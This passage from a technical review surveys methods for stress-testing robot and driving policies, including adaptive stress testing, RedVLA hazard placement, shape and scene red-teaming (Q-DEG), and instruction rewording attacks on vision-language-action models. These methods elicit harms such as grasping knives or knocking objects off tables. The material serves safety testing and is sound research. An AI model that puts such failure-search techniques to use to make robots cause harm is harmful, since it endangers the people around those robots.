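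The rule may not carry over to learned policies. Even for medical devices, the 97% may be too high, because another 233 recalls had too little detail to analyze and complicated faults are probably harder to document. Ordinary programs also branch on explicit conditions, while a policy responds to a whole camera image, which a tester can only partly describe with a list of factors. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software whose behavior depends on sequences of events, which is a serious problem here because compositional behaviors depend largely on sequence.

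*Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage* (Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker, 2025) extends coverage to the order of events. A tester can cover all 2,450 ordered pairs of 50 instructions in only two long runs, by giving the instructions in one order and then in reverse, if a pair counts as covered whenever its first instruction comes any time before its second. If the instructions include laying a towel on the stove and turning on the burner, one of the runs will have the robot lay down the towel some time before it turns on the burner. However, many orders are physically impossible, and the robot's response may depend on what came immediately before. The tester also controls only the instructions, so actions the robot adds on its own are covered only by chance.

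### Coverage tests of driving systems

Driving is easier to describe as a set of factors than kitchen work is, and engineers have used combinatorial testing on it for years. *ComOpT* (2021) describes a tool that builds scenarios from categories such as weather, maneuver and junction type. It chooses each new scenario to cover as many untested combinations as possible, such as a U-turn at a T-junction in the rain. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), the tool found numerous failures in Apollo, Baidu's driving system.

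In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) compared combinatorial testing with random testing and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most dangerous scenes found so far. They tested two prototype emergency-braking systems in scenes taken from the European crash-test program's protocols, with one to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians. All three methods used the same factors and ran similar numbers of tests. Three-way combinatorial testing found every type of fault on the researchers' list, but the other two methods did not always do so.

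Three factors may not be enough. *Analysing experimental results obtained when applying search* (2021), an earlier study of two emergency-braking systems, found that at least four factors had to interact to produce critical scenarios with high probability. The results are compatible because every test in a three-way array also contains many four-way combinations, some of which will be dangerous by chance. Klück and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how many factors driving tests need to cover.

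Factors such as speed and distance vary continuously, so testers must divide them into ranges or treat them separately from discrete factors. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) uses a covering array for the discrete factors and a guided search for the continuous ones. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) still describes combinatorial testing as a cornerstone technique, after which testers sample exact values from the chosen ranges and cluster the results to pick representative hazards.

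Spreading tests evenly also helps when nobody knows where the failures are. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) considers whether it is enough to test a policy on the most difficult tasks, and recommends spreading tests evenly over the possible inputs when those tasks expose no failures. This is good advice for finding unplanned behavior, because an easy scene can still lead a policy from one familiar task into another. But the tests vary only the factors that somebody listed, so the array will never include a closed lane if nobody listed closed lanes.

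### Searching for the most likely failure

Covering arrays are inefficient when a failure requires an exact sequence of events over many seconds. Adaptive stress testing searches for such sequences with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), the program acts as an opponent of the system under test by controlling disturbances, meaning anything uncertain in the surroundings, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or pedestrians' movements.

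A search works as follows:

1. The simulator starts from a fixed scene.
2. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance.
3. The simulator moves the scene forward by one step, with the policy responding as it normally would. It outputs the probability of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
4. If the run ends without a failure, the simulator also outputs how close it came to one.
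5. The program uses the resulting rewards to adjust its choices, and the next run begins.

The probabilities matter because a tester can almost always force a failure. An oncoming car can swerve into another at the last moment, and no driver could avoid it. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the failure that is most likely to happen:

$$\max\ \; p(x_0\mid s_0)\, p(x_1\mid s_1)\cdots p(x_{T-1}\mid s_{T-1})\quad\text{such that } s_T\in E$$

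Here $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at step $t$, $x_t$ is the disturbance that the program chooses, $p$ is its probability density, $T$ is the last step and $E$ is the set of states that count as failures. The reward at each step is

$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, or zero, and $d$ is the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failing. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the highest total belongs to the most probable sequence. If the gap between the bonus and the miss penalty is large enough, the program first learns to cause failures and then to cause them with less and less unusual disturbances.

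The tester doesn't need to see inside the policy or even the simulator, so the method suits end-to-end robot policies. In one version, the program chooses only the seeds of the random number generator, which determine the disturbances. It can return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds from the start.

### A pedestrian at a crossing

A small invented example shows how the reward works. A car approaches a crossing, and every half second the program chooses how strongly a pedestrian accelerates toward it. Pedestrians usually keep a steady pace, so suppose the acceleration has a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². Relative to the most probable choice, an acceleration of $a$ then adds

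$$-\frac{a^2}{2\times 0.5^2}=-2a^2$$

to the reward. A collision adds nothing. A run without one loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every meter between the car and the pedestrian at the end. This is the penalty that Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used in a crosswalk experiment.

| Run | Pedestrian's acceleration | Result | Likelihood term | End penalty | Total |
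|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3 m apart | 0 | −13,000 | −13,000 |
| 2 | 0.5 m/s² for one step | 1 m apart | −0.5 | −11,000 | −11,000.5 |
| 3 | 1 m/s² for four steps | Collision | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| 4 | 0.5 m/s² for two steps | Collision | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Neither run 1 nor run 2 ended in a collision, but the miss penalty ranks run 2 higher, so the program can improve before it has found any failure. Runs 3 and 4 both ended in collisions, and the likelihood term ranks run 4 higher because it is about $e^{7}\approx 1{,}100$ times as likely as run 3. The search therefore returns run 4.

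This ranking depends on the assumed behavior of pedestrians. If real pedestrians often suddenly start running, a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² makes run 3 seem much less likely than it is. The result is only the most likely failure, according to the model, among those the search found.

### Results with aircraft, cars and ships

The early results come from aviation, where Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison, random sampling with the same computing time found none. However, many of the failures required very unusual flying, such as a pilot initially maneuvering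 against the system's instruction.

One of the three-aircraft failures resembles a dangerous compositional behavior. The aircraft exchange messages in pairs so that one climbs while the other descends. In rare cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. The system then gave every pilot the same climb rate, and the aircraft drew closer horizontally without separating vertically. Each message was ordinary for two aircraft, and the danger came from combining them. The developers already knew about this problem, but the search found it without being given a description of the mechanism.

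Lee and colleagues also built a differential version of the method, which runs two systems in parallel and rewards the program when one fails and the other does not. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 paths on which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. With the roles reversed, it found 39 on which only TCAS failed. After retraining a policy, a robot developer could use the same approach to look for failures that the previous version avoided.

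Koren and colleagues applied the method to cars in 2018. Their simulated car approached a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while the search program controlled one or two pedestrians and the errors in the car's sensors. They compared Monte Carlo tree search, the technique used for the aircraft, with deep reinforcement learning. Tree search builds a branching record of choices and returns to the promising branches, while deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. Both found collisions in all three test scenes, but the collisions the network found were more probable. In two scenes the network needed about 800,000 and 1 million simulator steps, against 491 million and 1.61 billion for tree search. In the third scene it needed 43% as many steps as tree search by Koren and colleagues' own figures, although they say it always needed less than 1% as many.

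That scene was the only one in which the researchers blamed the car. The pedestrian barely had to deviate from a steady walk, because the car ignored people until they stepped into the road and then had too little time to brake. The researchers knew about this weakness in advance and had chosen a simple driving program to demonstrate the method. The experiment shows that the search can find a known fault, which is weaker evidence than finding one nobody suspected.

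Other researchers soon applied the method elsewhere. For example, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes it to reward the program once per run instead of at every step.

In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (November 2026), Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues tested a ship's collision-avoidance system by letting a search program direct several other vessels. An earlier version with one other vessel had found only near-collisions. Programs that steer the other vessel at every step tend to make it chase the ship in unrealistic ways, so the newer program chooses waypoints instead, each of which must bring the vessel closer to its destination. The program also has a memory of past observations, because much of the simulator's state is hidden. Sitorus and colleagues report that it worked in different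 kinds of encounter and could also be made to work against another version of the collision-avoidance system. If that holds for robots, developers will not need to start the search from scratch each time they retrain a policy.

### Unavoidable crashes and repeated ones

In the worked example's best-scoring failure, the pedestrian drifts into the car, and the driver may have done nothing wrong. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe such failures as one of the method's two main faults. The other is that the search keeps finding the same kind of failure. They changed the reward to address both faults.

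To exclude unavoidable crashes, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules about safe distances and how drivers must respond when the distance becomes too short. With no reaction delay, the rules put the safe distance from a stationary obstacle ahead at

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $b$ is the braking it must apply. At 11.1 m/s and the braking rate that Corso and colleagues chose, this is about 9 meters. A collision then counts as a failure only if the car broke the rules for more than a set fraction of the run:

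$$E_{\text{RSS}}=\{\tau\in E : f_{\text{imp}}(\tau)>f_{\text{crit}}\}$$

Here $\tau$ is a run, $f_{\text{imp}}$ is the fraction of its steps in which the car responded improperly, and $f_{\text{crit}}$ is the threshold. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common collisions. With the new reward, the car responded improperly at some point in every run that had a collision, and in most of those runs it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors led the car to drive straight into a pedestrian without stopping.

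These verdicts depend on the chosen settings. Corso and colleagues assumed no reaction delay because their simulated car had none. If the delay were half a second, the full formula would give a safe distance of about 15 meters instead of 9, and some cars judged blameless would be judged at fault. Household robots have no comparable set of rules, so their developers would first have to decide what counts as a proper response to, say, a child reaching for a knife.

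To reduce repetition, Corso and colleagues gave the program a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those it had already found. They split each path into $n$ segments, took the average position $c$ in each and calculated

$$D(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert c_1^i-c_2^i\rVert$$

In a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, the program found 25 failures with the original reward, and in all of them a pedestrian walked up to a stopped car. With the bonus, it again found 25. A car came too close to a pedestrian in 4 of these, two cars came too close to each other in 6, and a pedestrian still caused the other 15. Corso and colleagues had not yet combined the two changes.

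Distance between paths is also a poor measure for a robot arm. The arm follows almost the same path whether it lifts a napkin or a phone off a plate, while two harmless ways of folding a shirt may follow very different paths. A measure based on the policy embedding would probably work better. Some later searches make variety a main goal.

### Moving failures from a cheap simulator to a detailed one

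Even an efficient search needs many thousands of simulator steps, which takes a lot of computation when each step includes realistic physics and camera images. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing and the Backward Algorithm*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first ran the search in a simple simulator and then transferred the failure it found to a more detailed one.

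The backward algorithm uses the failure from the simple simulator as a demonstration for the search program. Training in the detailed simulator starts ten steps before the end of that run, when the collision is close and the program has little to learn. Once the program causes a failure from there, the starting point moves back four steps, and training continues until the program can cause a failure from the beginning of the run. The program may depart from the original run, which helps when the same failure unfolds slightly differently in the detailed simulator. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a failure, the algorithm rejects the original failure as an artifact of the simple simulator.

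Koren and colleagues tested the algorithm on a car and a pedestrian at a crosswalk, with four kinds of difference between the simulators. The table shows how many detailed steps each method took to find a failure:

| What the simple simulator lacked | Direct search | Backward algorithm | Share of direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 44.1% |
| Precise numbers | 46,800 | 13,320 | 28.5% |
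| Filtering of noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 41.5% |
| A realistic laser-based perception system | 135,000 | 6,330 | 4.7% |

When the two simulators accepted the same kinds of disturbance, the researchers could also reuse the network trained in the simple one. This cut the share to 34.0% in the first test and 6.1% in the next two. But in other trials, a reused network found no failure while a newly trained one did, so they recommend trying the reused network first and training a new one if it finds no failure.

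They also connected the method to DriveSim, a detailed simulator made by Nvidia, and found a failure in 4,060 steps. This took 10 hours, or about 9 seconds a step. At that speed, a direct search of 135,000 steps would take two weeks. The demonstration still used the same simple driving program, not a full self-driving system.

The savings for a VLA might be smaller. A simple driving program can run on the positions and speeds of nearby objects, but a VLA needs camera images, so even a simple simulator has to draw the scene. If the images are crude, the policy may not react to the sponge or the wet plate that would set off an unplanned action in a real kitchen. Koren and colleagues warn that starting from failures in the simple simulator biases the search against failures that occur only in the detailed one, and that the method therefore does not estimate the overall probability of failure.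 Simulators that learn to generate images may eventually look more realistic, but they introduce errors of their own.

### The failure has to be defined first

Adaptive stress testing can't start until someone has defined $E$, the set of states that count as failures. Collisions are easy to define because a computer can check whether two vehicles overlap, but unplanned behavior is much harder. Suppose $E$ contains only collisions, and a car avoids a hazard by entering a closed lane that happens to be empty. The run ends without a failure, so the stress-testing program is penalized and learns to do something else. A robot that lays a towel on a cold stove and later lights the burner also passes, unless someone thought to define a towel on a lit burner as a failure. A harmless surprise, such as GEN-1.5's unrequested sorting, earns the program no reward either.

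Unlike guided searches, covering arrays let testers choose scenes without deciding what would count as a failure. Testers need a definition only to score the runs automatically, and a person who watches the recordings can still notice behavior that the definition doesn't cover. Guided searches also produce recordings that someone could watch. In the two-aircraft experiment, Lee and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs for each of 100 encounters, or 200,000 in all, and the search returned the best run from each encounter. A robot developer could review a sample of the discarded runs for surprises, although the search would have steered many of them toward the failure the developer had defined.

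Lee and colleagues note that the tester can choose any event, so in principle a developer could set the search to look for novelty itself. $E$ would then contain the runs that fit the working definition of compositional behavior, including surprises that nobody had imagined individually. The search would be only as good as the detector used to identify novelty, and it would exploit any weakness in that detector. For example, if dimmer lighting made an ordinary sequence look unfamiliar to the detector, the search would soon favor ordinary sequences in dim light.

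## Adversarial scene generation for robot policies

Adaptive stress testing changes what happens during a run. The behavior of a robot arm at a table also depends heavily on conditions set before it moves, such as which objects are present, their shapes, where the lamp and camera stand, and how the instruction is worded. Several research groups therefore search over starting scenes and instructions. They call this red teaming, a security term for deliberately searching for conditions that bring out bad behavior. These conditions can be ordinary, such as a knife lying near a pear.

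### Placing one hazard where the robot will meet it

The most direct version appeared in April 2026. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, take a scene that a VLA normally handles well, add one hazardous object, and shift the object until the robot does harm with it. They write the aim as

$$\max_{s_0',\,l'}\ \mathbb{E}\left[J_{C}(\tau)\right]\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[J_R(\tau)\right]\ge\delta$$

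Here $s_0'$ is the altered starting scene, $l'$ is the instruction, $\tau$ is a rollout, $J_C$ measures the harm done in it, $J_R$ measures progress on the task, and $\delta$ is the progress that counts as success. The condition on the right keeps the task feasible. Without it, a tester could surround the robot with wine glasses and learn only that the robot breaks them. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and changed only the hazard.

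An object in a far corner of the table tests nothing, because the robot ignores it. The researchers therefore first record the robot doing the task without the hazard and note where the gripper goes, how fast it moves and when it closes. Simple rules then mark three kinds of region:

- the corridor through which the gripper travels, where it may knock something over;
- the places where it closes on objects, where it may pick up the wrong one;
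- the places where it moves back and forth, where it may strike something repeatedly.

The hazard starts in one of these regions. If a run ends without the harm, the program moves the hazard from its current position $p_k$ toward a point $x^*$ on the path that the gripper has just taken:

$$p_{k+1}=p_k+\alpha_k\,\frac{x^*-p_k}{\lVert x^*-p_k\rVert}$$

For a collision, $x^*$ is the point where the gripper came closest to the hazard. For a wrongful grasp, it is the nearest point where the gripper closed. The fraction gives only a direction, so $\alpha_k$ is the distance moved, normally 1 centimeter. If the new position would push two objects into each other, the program halves the distance until the scene is physically possible. The hazard stays at the same height. The search ends when the harm occurs or after ten rounds, so it moves the hazard by at most 10 centimeters.

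If a glass stands 4 centimeters from the gripper's path and the path stays the same, the gripper reaches the glass within four rounds. If the robot steers around the glass, the next round uses the new path. The program needs only the path, not the policy's internal calculations, so it works on any robot. Starting the hazard at a random position gave clearly worse results, so much of the success comes from the choice of region. The hazard's orientation made little difference.

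### Immediate, cumulative and conditional harms

RedVLA recognizes harm through predicates, which are yes-or-no tests that the simulator applies at every step, such as whether the gripper is holding a knife. Zhang and colleagues combine them in three ways. An immediate harm occurs as soon as one predicate $\phi$ is true. A cumulative harm occurs when a predicate has been true on more than $\eta$ steps, as when an arm keeps bumping a vase:

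$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\phi(s_t,a_t)>\eta$$

A conditional harm needs two predicates in order, where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$:

$$\text{there are } t_1<t_2 \text{ with } \phi_{\text{pre}}(s_{t_1},a_{t_1})=1 \text{ and } \phi_{\text{cons}}(s_{t_2},a_{t_2})=1$$

The researchers tested six VLAs on ten sets of hazardous scenes in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. The table shows how often the intended harm occurred. The averages for each type are calculated from the researchers' results for individual sets.

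| Model | Immediate | Cumulative | Conditional | All ten sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 94.9% | 86.5% | 26.2% | 64.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.9% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| VLA-Adapter | 94.0% | 96.8% | 81.7% | 89.9% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 95.8% | 95.1% | 86.0% | 91.6% |
| π0 | 96.6% | 98.1% | 87.0% | 93.2% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 95.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average of 66.1% for conditional harms, although the individual results average about 77%. Either way, most of the shortfall comes from OpenVLA, the weakest model, which often fails at long tasks and so may never reach the second act. For the other five models, harms that need two acts in order were nearly as easy to produce as harms that need only one. Judging from the percentages, each conditional set probably held only three to five scenes, run ten times each, so differences of a few points between models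 mean little.

These rates come from scenes that a program adjusted until something went wrong, so they don't measure how often robots do harm in ordinary kitchens. They also make more capable robots look worse. OpenVLA-OFT did harm more often than OpenVLA, although it completes 97.1% of tasks in the original scenes and OpenVLA completes 76.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that following instructions better may make unsafe behavior more likely. A simpler explanation is that the hazard is on the route to the task, so a robot that takes that route more reliably also meets the hazard more often.

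A broken policy that moves its arm aimlessly would also hit things, so the researchers checked what else the robot did in each unsafe run. In most of these runs it finished its task or at least touched an object the task involved, and only a small share were "collapses", in which it touched none. But touching one such object is weak evidence that a policy works. In one of the conditional sets, all six models went for the hazard instead and never completed the task.

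The harms also occurred on real robots. Zhang and colleagues ran π0 and π0.5 on Franka arms that had to put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl. Before adding any hazards, they found that the arms succeeded in over 90% of trials. Then they laid a knife on the target object or stood cups along the arm's path. The robot picked up the knife during the cup and pear tasks and knocked over cups during the carrot and pear tasks. The researchers caused the harm they intended in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task.

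Picking up the knife fits the working definition of an unplanned compositional behavior if no demonstration showed it, because it pairs a familiar grasp with a new object and nobody asked for it. However, the cup experiment by He and colleagues suggests that the policy may have repeated a learned motion for grasping a pear while a knife was on top, rather than responding to the knife.

### How far the conditional type tests dangerous combinations

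The conditional type is the closest existing test for two acts that are each safe alone but dangerous in sequence. For the dish towel on the cold stove, the first predicate could be "the gripper has released a towel on the burner" and the second "the burner is on". A search over scenes could look for a towel position that leads the robot to leave the towel on the burner and then turn the burner on.

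RedVLA requires a tester to specify a harm in advance as a pair of predicates, and searches for a scene that produces it. For example, the harm might be that the robot puts a towel on a burner and then lights the burner. If the danger comes from a combination that nobody specified, the run ends with no harm recorded and the program moves the hazard somewhere else. The predicates must also occur in the specified order. A robot that lights the burner and then drops the towel on it does not satisfy the formula, so the tester has to write a second test for that case.

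The formula can also raise false alarms, because it requires only that the first event came earlier, not that its effect lasted. A robot that lays down the towel, takes it away and then lights the burner would count as unsafe unless the tester wrote the second predicate to check that the towel was still there.

Another restriction is that RedVLA adds only one object. This makes a result easy to interpret, because the robot is known to handle the rest of the scene. But in a kitchen, a policy may switch from one task to another because of a combination of objects, such as a wet plate next to a cloth. RedVLA also keeps the instruction and the task fixed, so it doesn't test what happens when one job follows another, where a towel left over from the first might matter.

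Zhang and colleagues used their unsafe runs to train a monitor that reads π0's internal features and stops the robot when the risk looks high. It cut the rate of harm from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks it was trained on, and from 98.3% to 46.7% on two new tasks. It also lowered success in ordinary scenes by about 4 and 10 percentage points. The monitor learned only from kinds of harm that people had named, so there is no reason to expect similar results for other kinds.

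### Reshaping objects until the robot fails

Another way to vary a scene is to change the shapes of its objects. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) start with a computer model of an object the robot manipulates well, such as a mustard bottle. They choose "handle" points on its surface to pull or push and "anchor" points to hold still, and software bends the rest of the surface smoothly between them. A vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text) can suggest handle points that seem likely to matter for the task while keeping the object plausible.

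The search then tries many sets of displacements at once. In simulation, the robot attempts its task with each reshaped object from several starting positions. The program keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, copies them, moves a random selection of handle points in each copy, and repeats the test. Moving only some of the points lets the program adjust details, such as the curve of a surface that the gripper touches, while keeping a promising overall shape.

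The method worked on grasping, drawer opening and plugging in a connector. Across 22 household objects, the worst shapes reduced grasping success by an average of 76.3% relative to its original level, so a robot that had succeeded 80% of the time would succeed about 19% of the time. With a limit on how far the handles could move, the reduction was still 58.3%. However, random reshaping without any search reduced success by 63.3%, so the search accounts for only part of the drop.

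Goel and colleagues also printed some of the shapes in plastic and gave them to real robots:

| Task and object | Original shape | Reshaped |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a plug, first shape | 90% | 22.5% |
| Inserting a plug, second shape | 90% | 55% |
| Grasping a mustard bottle | 80% | 30% |
| Grasping a screwdriver | 90% | 35% |

Each reshaped plug went through 40 trials and each grasping object through 20. After the policy trained further in simulation on the bad plug shapes, its success rates on the real plugs rose to 90% and 82.5%. This is good evidence that the simulator found real weaknesses, at least for rigid objects.

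A robot's response to a slipped bottle might be a compositional behavior, though the slip itself isn't. Awkward shapes could be a good way to provoke improvised recoveries like GEN-1's with the slipping washer. But Goel and colleagues' search would discard the shapes that led to such recoveries, because it keeps only those on which the robot fails, and it counts a recovery as a success.

### An archive instead of a single worst case

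A search for the worst case tends to return the same case many times, so Corso and colleagues added a bonus for unusual paths. Quality-diversity search builds in variety by keeping an archive of different cases, each the best found of its kind.

A common version, MAP-Elites, works like this. The tester picks a few measurements, called descriptors, and divides their possible values into a grid. For a robot clearing a table, the descriptors might be how many objects it touches and how long it takes. The program tries a scene, measures the run and finds the matching cell. If the cell is empty, the scene goes in. If another scene is already there, the one with the higher score stays. The program then makes new scenes by altering ones from the archive. In symbols, for each cell $b$ it looks for

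$$x_b^*=\arg\max_{x}\ f(x)\quad\text{such that } x \text{ falls in cell } b$$

where $x$ is a scene and $f$ is its score, for example how often the robot fails in it. A mild failure can therefore stay in the archive as long as no worse one of the same kind turns up. Mild cases also serve as stepping stones, because a small change to one of them may lead to a serious failure that the program would not have reached from the current worst case.

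*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park, 2025) used the method to build rough ground for Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot. Each terrain consists of eight overlapping bumps or hollows, described by 64 numbers. The descriptors are the mix of five kinds of error the robot made, such as stumbling, moving at the wrong speed or facing the wrong way, and whether its pelvis hit the ground. The robot crossed each terrain 20 times. After 1,000 rounds of 200 terrains, or 4 million crossings, the archive held 930 terrains.

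One of the terrains revealed behavior the researchers had not expected. On a narrow platform of a particular width, the robot consistently turned toward one side. The researchers say tests on hand-made terrain might have missed this, since it happened only at that width. The search could find the fault without anyone suspecting it, but only because facing the wrong way was on the list of errors. A person then had to look at the terrain to see what the robot was doing.

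The researchers also deducted points when a terrain gave different results from one crossing to the next. This is useful for reproducing faults, but it makes it harder to find behavior that appears only sometimes, as Generalist's unrequested sorting did.

### Working through Q-DEG

Testers can simulate walking millions of times, but running a VLA takes too much compute for that. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes Q-DEG, a version of quality diversity search for VLAs. Q-DEG changes settings in a physics simulator, so the tester knows exactly what differs between two scenes. Other teams instead alter or generate the images that a policy receives, as in RoboART and Google's tests with its Veo video model.

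Each scene has 25 settings. Six set the camera's position and angle, three the lamp's position, three the color of the table background, three the color of reflections, and ten the positions of objects. A random change can make the instruction false. For example, "pick up the bowl next to the plate" makes no sense if the bowl is at the far end of the table. A repair step then moves the objects just enough to make the instruction fit again, and the search receives less reward when a scene needs repair.

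The VLA attempts the task four times in each scene. The score is the share of failures, except that a scene in which all four attempts fail gets zero:

$$\hat P(\theta)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if all four runs fail}\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{\text{number of successes}}{4} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the 25 settings. The possible scores are therefore 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Setting aside the scenes that always fail stops the search from filling the archive with impossible ones, such as a camera that points away from the table. It also guarantees at least one success in each difficult scene, which Zhao and colleagues use for further training.

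With only four runs, the rule can label a scene hopeless even though the robot can do the task there. If a robot succeeds in 10% of runs in a scene, the chance that all four fail is $0.9^4$, or about 66%, so the rule would mislabel about two thirds of such scenes.

Zhao and colleagues define the archive's cells using the policy embedding. At the start of each run, they record the activity in the network's last layer before the action output, then average it over the four runs. This gives 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model. They reduce these to the two combinations that vary most between scenes and divide the resulting plane into 100 × 100 cells. Two scenes share a cell if the policy represents them similarly. The search tries to maximize the sum of every cell's highest score, so copies of the same failure count only once.

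To choose new scenes, Q-DEG keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the 25 settings, draws eight scenes at a time and shifts the distribution toward those that earn a high reward. The reward is the scene's score minus a threshold $t$ for its cell. The threshold starts at zero and rises gradually:

$$t\leftarrow 0.9\,t+0.1\max(\hat P,\,t)$$

Suppose the robot fails three of four runs in a scene whose cell is empty. The scene earns 0.75, and the threshold rises to 0.075. The next scene with the same score in that cell earns 0.675, and the one after that about 0.61. After eleven such scenes, another would earn less than 0.24. A scene in an empty cell would then earn more, at 0.25, even if the robot failed only one of four runs there. This gradually shifts the search away from failures it has already found.

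### What variety gains

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with small random changes to the original scene and with a search that used the same distribution but maximized only failures. They tested three VLAs on ten LIBERO tasks that the models complete almost every time. Each method had 3,200 runs, enough for 800 scenes, and all three found hundreds of scenes in which the robot sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. For two of the models, Q-DEG and the failure-only search found about the same number of these scenes, but those from the failure-only search clustered around a few arrangements. Q-DEG's scenes differed more from one another, according to a separate image-recognition network. For π0.5, the hardest model to make fail, Q-DEG also found more scenes than the failure-only search.

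Sampling evenly across the whole range of each setting worked poorly because most of the scenes were too hard. Of 800 scenes, an average of 0 were usable for the π0-FAST model, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5.

The researchers then trained each model further on its own successful runs in the difficult scenes. The table shows average success on the original tasks and on new scenes from all three methods.

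| Model | Before | Trained on random scenes | Trained on failure-only scenes | Trained on Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| π0.5 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Q-DEG performed best for every model, but its lead over the failure-only search for π0.5 was under two points. On scenes from the failure-only search, the π0.5 trained with Q-DEG scored 58.0%, against 69.2% for the one trained with the failure-only search. All of the training also lowered the models' success on the original tasks, by 2.4 to 7.2 points with Q-DEG.

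Q-DEG has a more basic limit as a way to find unplanned behavior. Its embedding comes from the start of the run, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as the VLA's "first impression" of the scene. The archive therefore contains different starting situations rather than different behaviors. A robot that unloads the dishwasher normally and one that stops halfway to wipe the counter would share a cell if their first camera images looked alike. Compressing the embedding to two numbers also keeps only about half of the variation between scenes. With 800 scenes for a grid of 10,000 cells, at least 92% of the cells stay empty.

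In trials on a real arm, the researchers plotted where the gripper ended up. When a model that had not trained on difficult scenes had to pick up a bowl next to a plate, the gripper often went to the same empty spot to one side. A success rate alone would have hidden this pattern, because all misses count the same.

### The same idea applied to instructions

A tester can keep the scene fixed and vary the instruction, since people word requests in many ways. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o, a vision-language model, a picture of the robot's surroundings and a short name for the task. They asked it for instructions that users might plausibly give but that would be difficult for the robot. The robot tried each instruction, and those that led to failure went back to GPT-4o as examples for the next round. In each round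 GPT-4o wrote five sets of instructions, and the program kept the set whose instructions differed most from one another.

OpenVLA's success rate at picking up a Coke can fell from 76.0% with the standard instruction to 30.8% with the generated ones. It succeeded with "Grip the can gently and lift it off the surface" but failed with "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can." Karnik and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which wordings failed, so users can't learn to avoid them.

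They also asked for instructions that should make objects move gently or not at all. A robot told to turn a blue object by 10 degrees and keep it in place instead made one or more objects fall off the table. This is one of the few published tests in which researchers gave a robot harmless requests and then looked for harm, and it needed no list of dangerous combinations. But they counted only an object falling off the table as unsafe, and they show pictures of individual runs without saying how many runs they looked at. The results show that a harmless instruction can lead to unsafe motion, but not how often this happens.

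Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, added an archive and called the method Q-DIG. It has eight cells, one for each style of wording, including slang, rare words, needless adverbs and step-by-step directions. A vision-language model rewrites an instruction from the archive in a chosen style, the robot tries it several times, and a language model judges which style it really has. The score is

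$$J(c)=p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the robot's success rate with instruction $c$. The score is highest when the robot succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Like Q-DEG's rule about scenes that always fail, this steers the search away from absurd cases.

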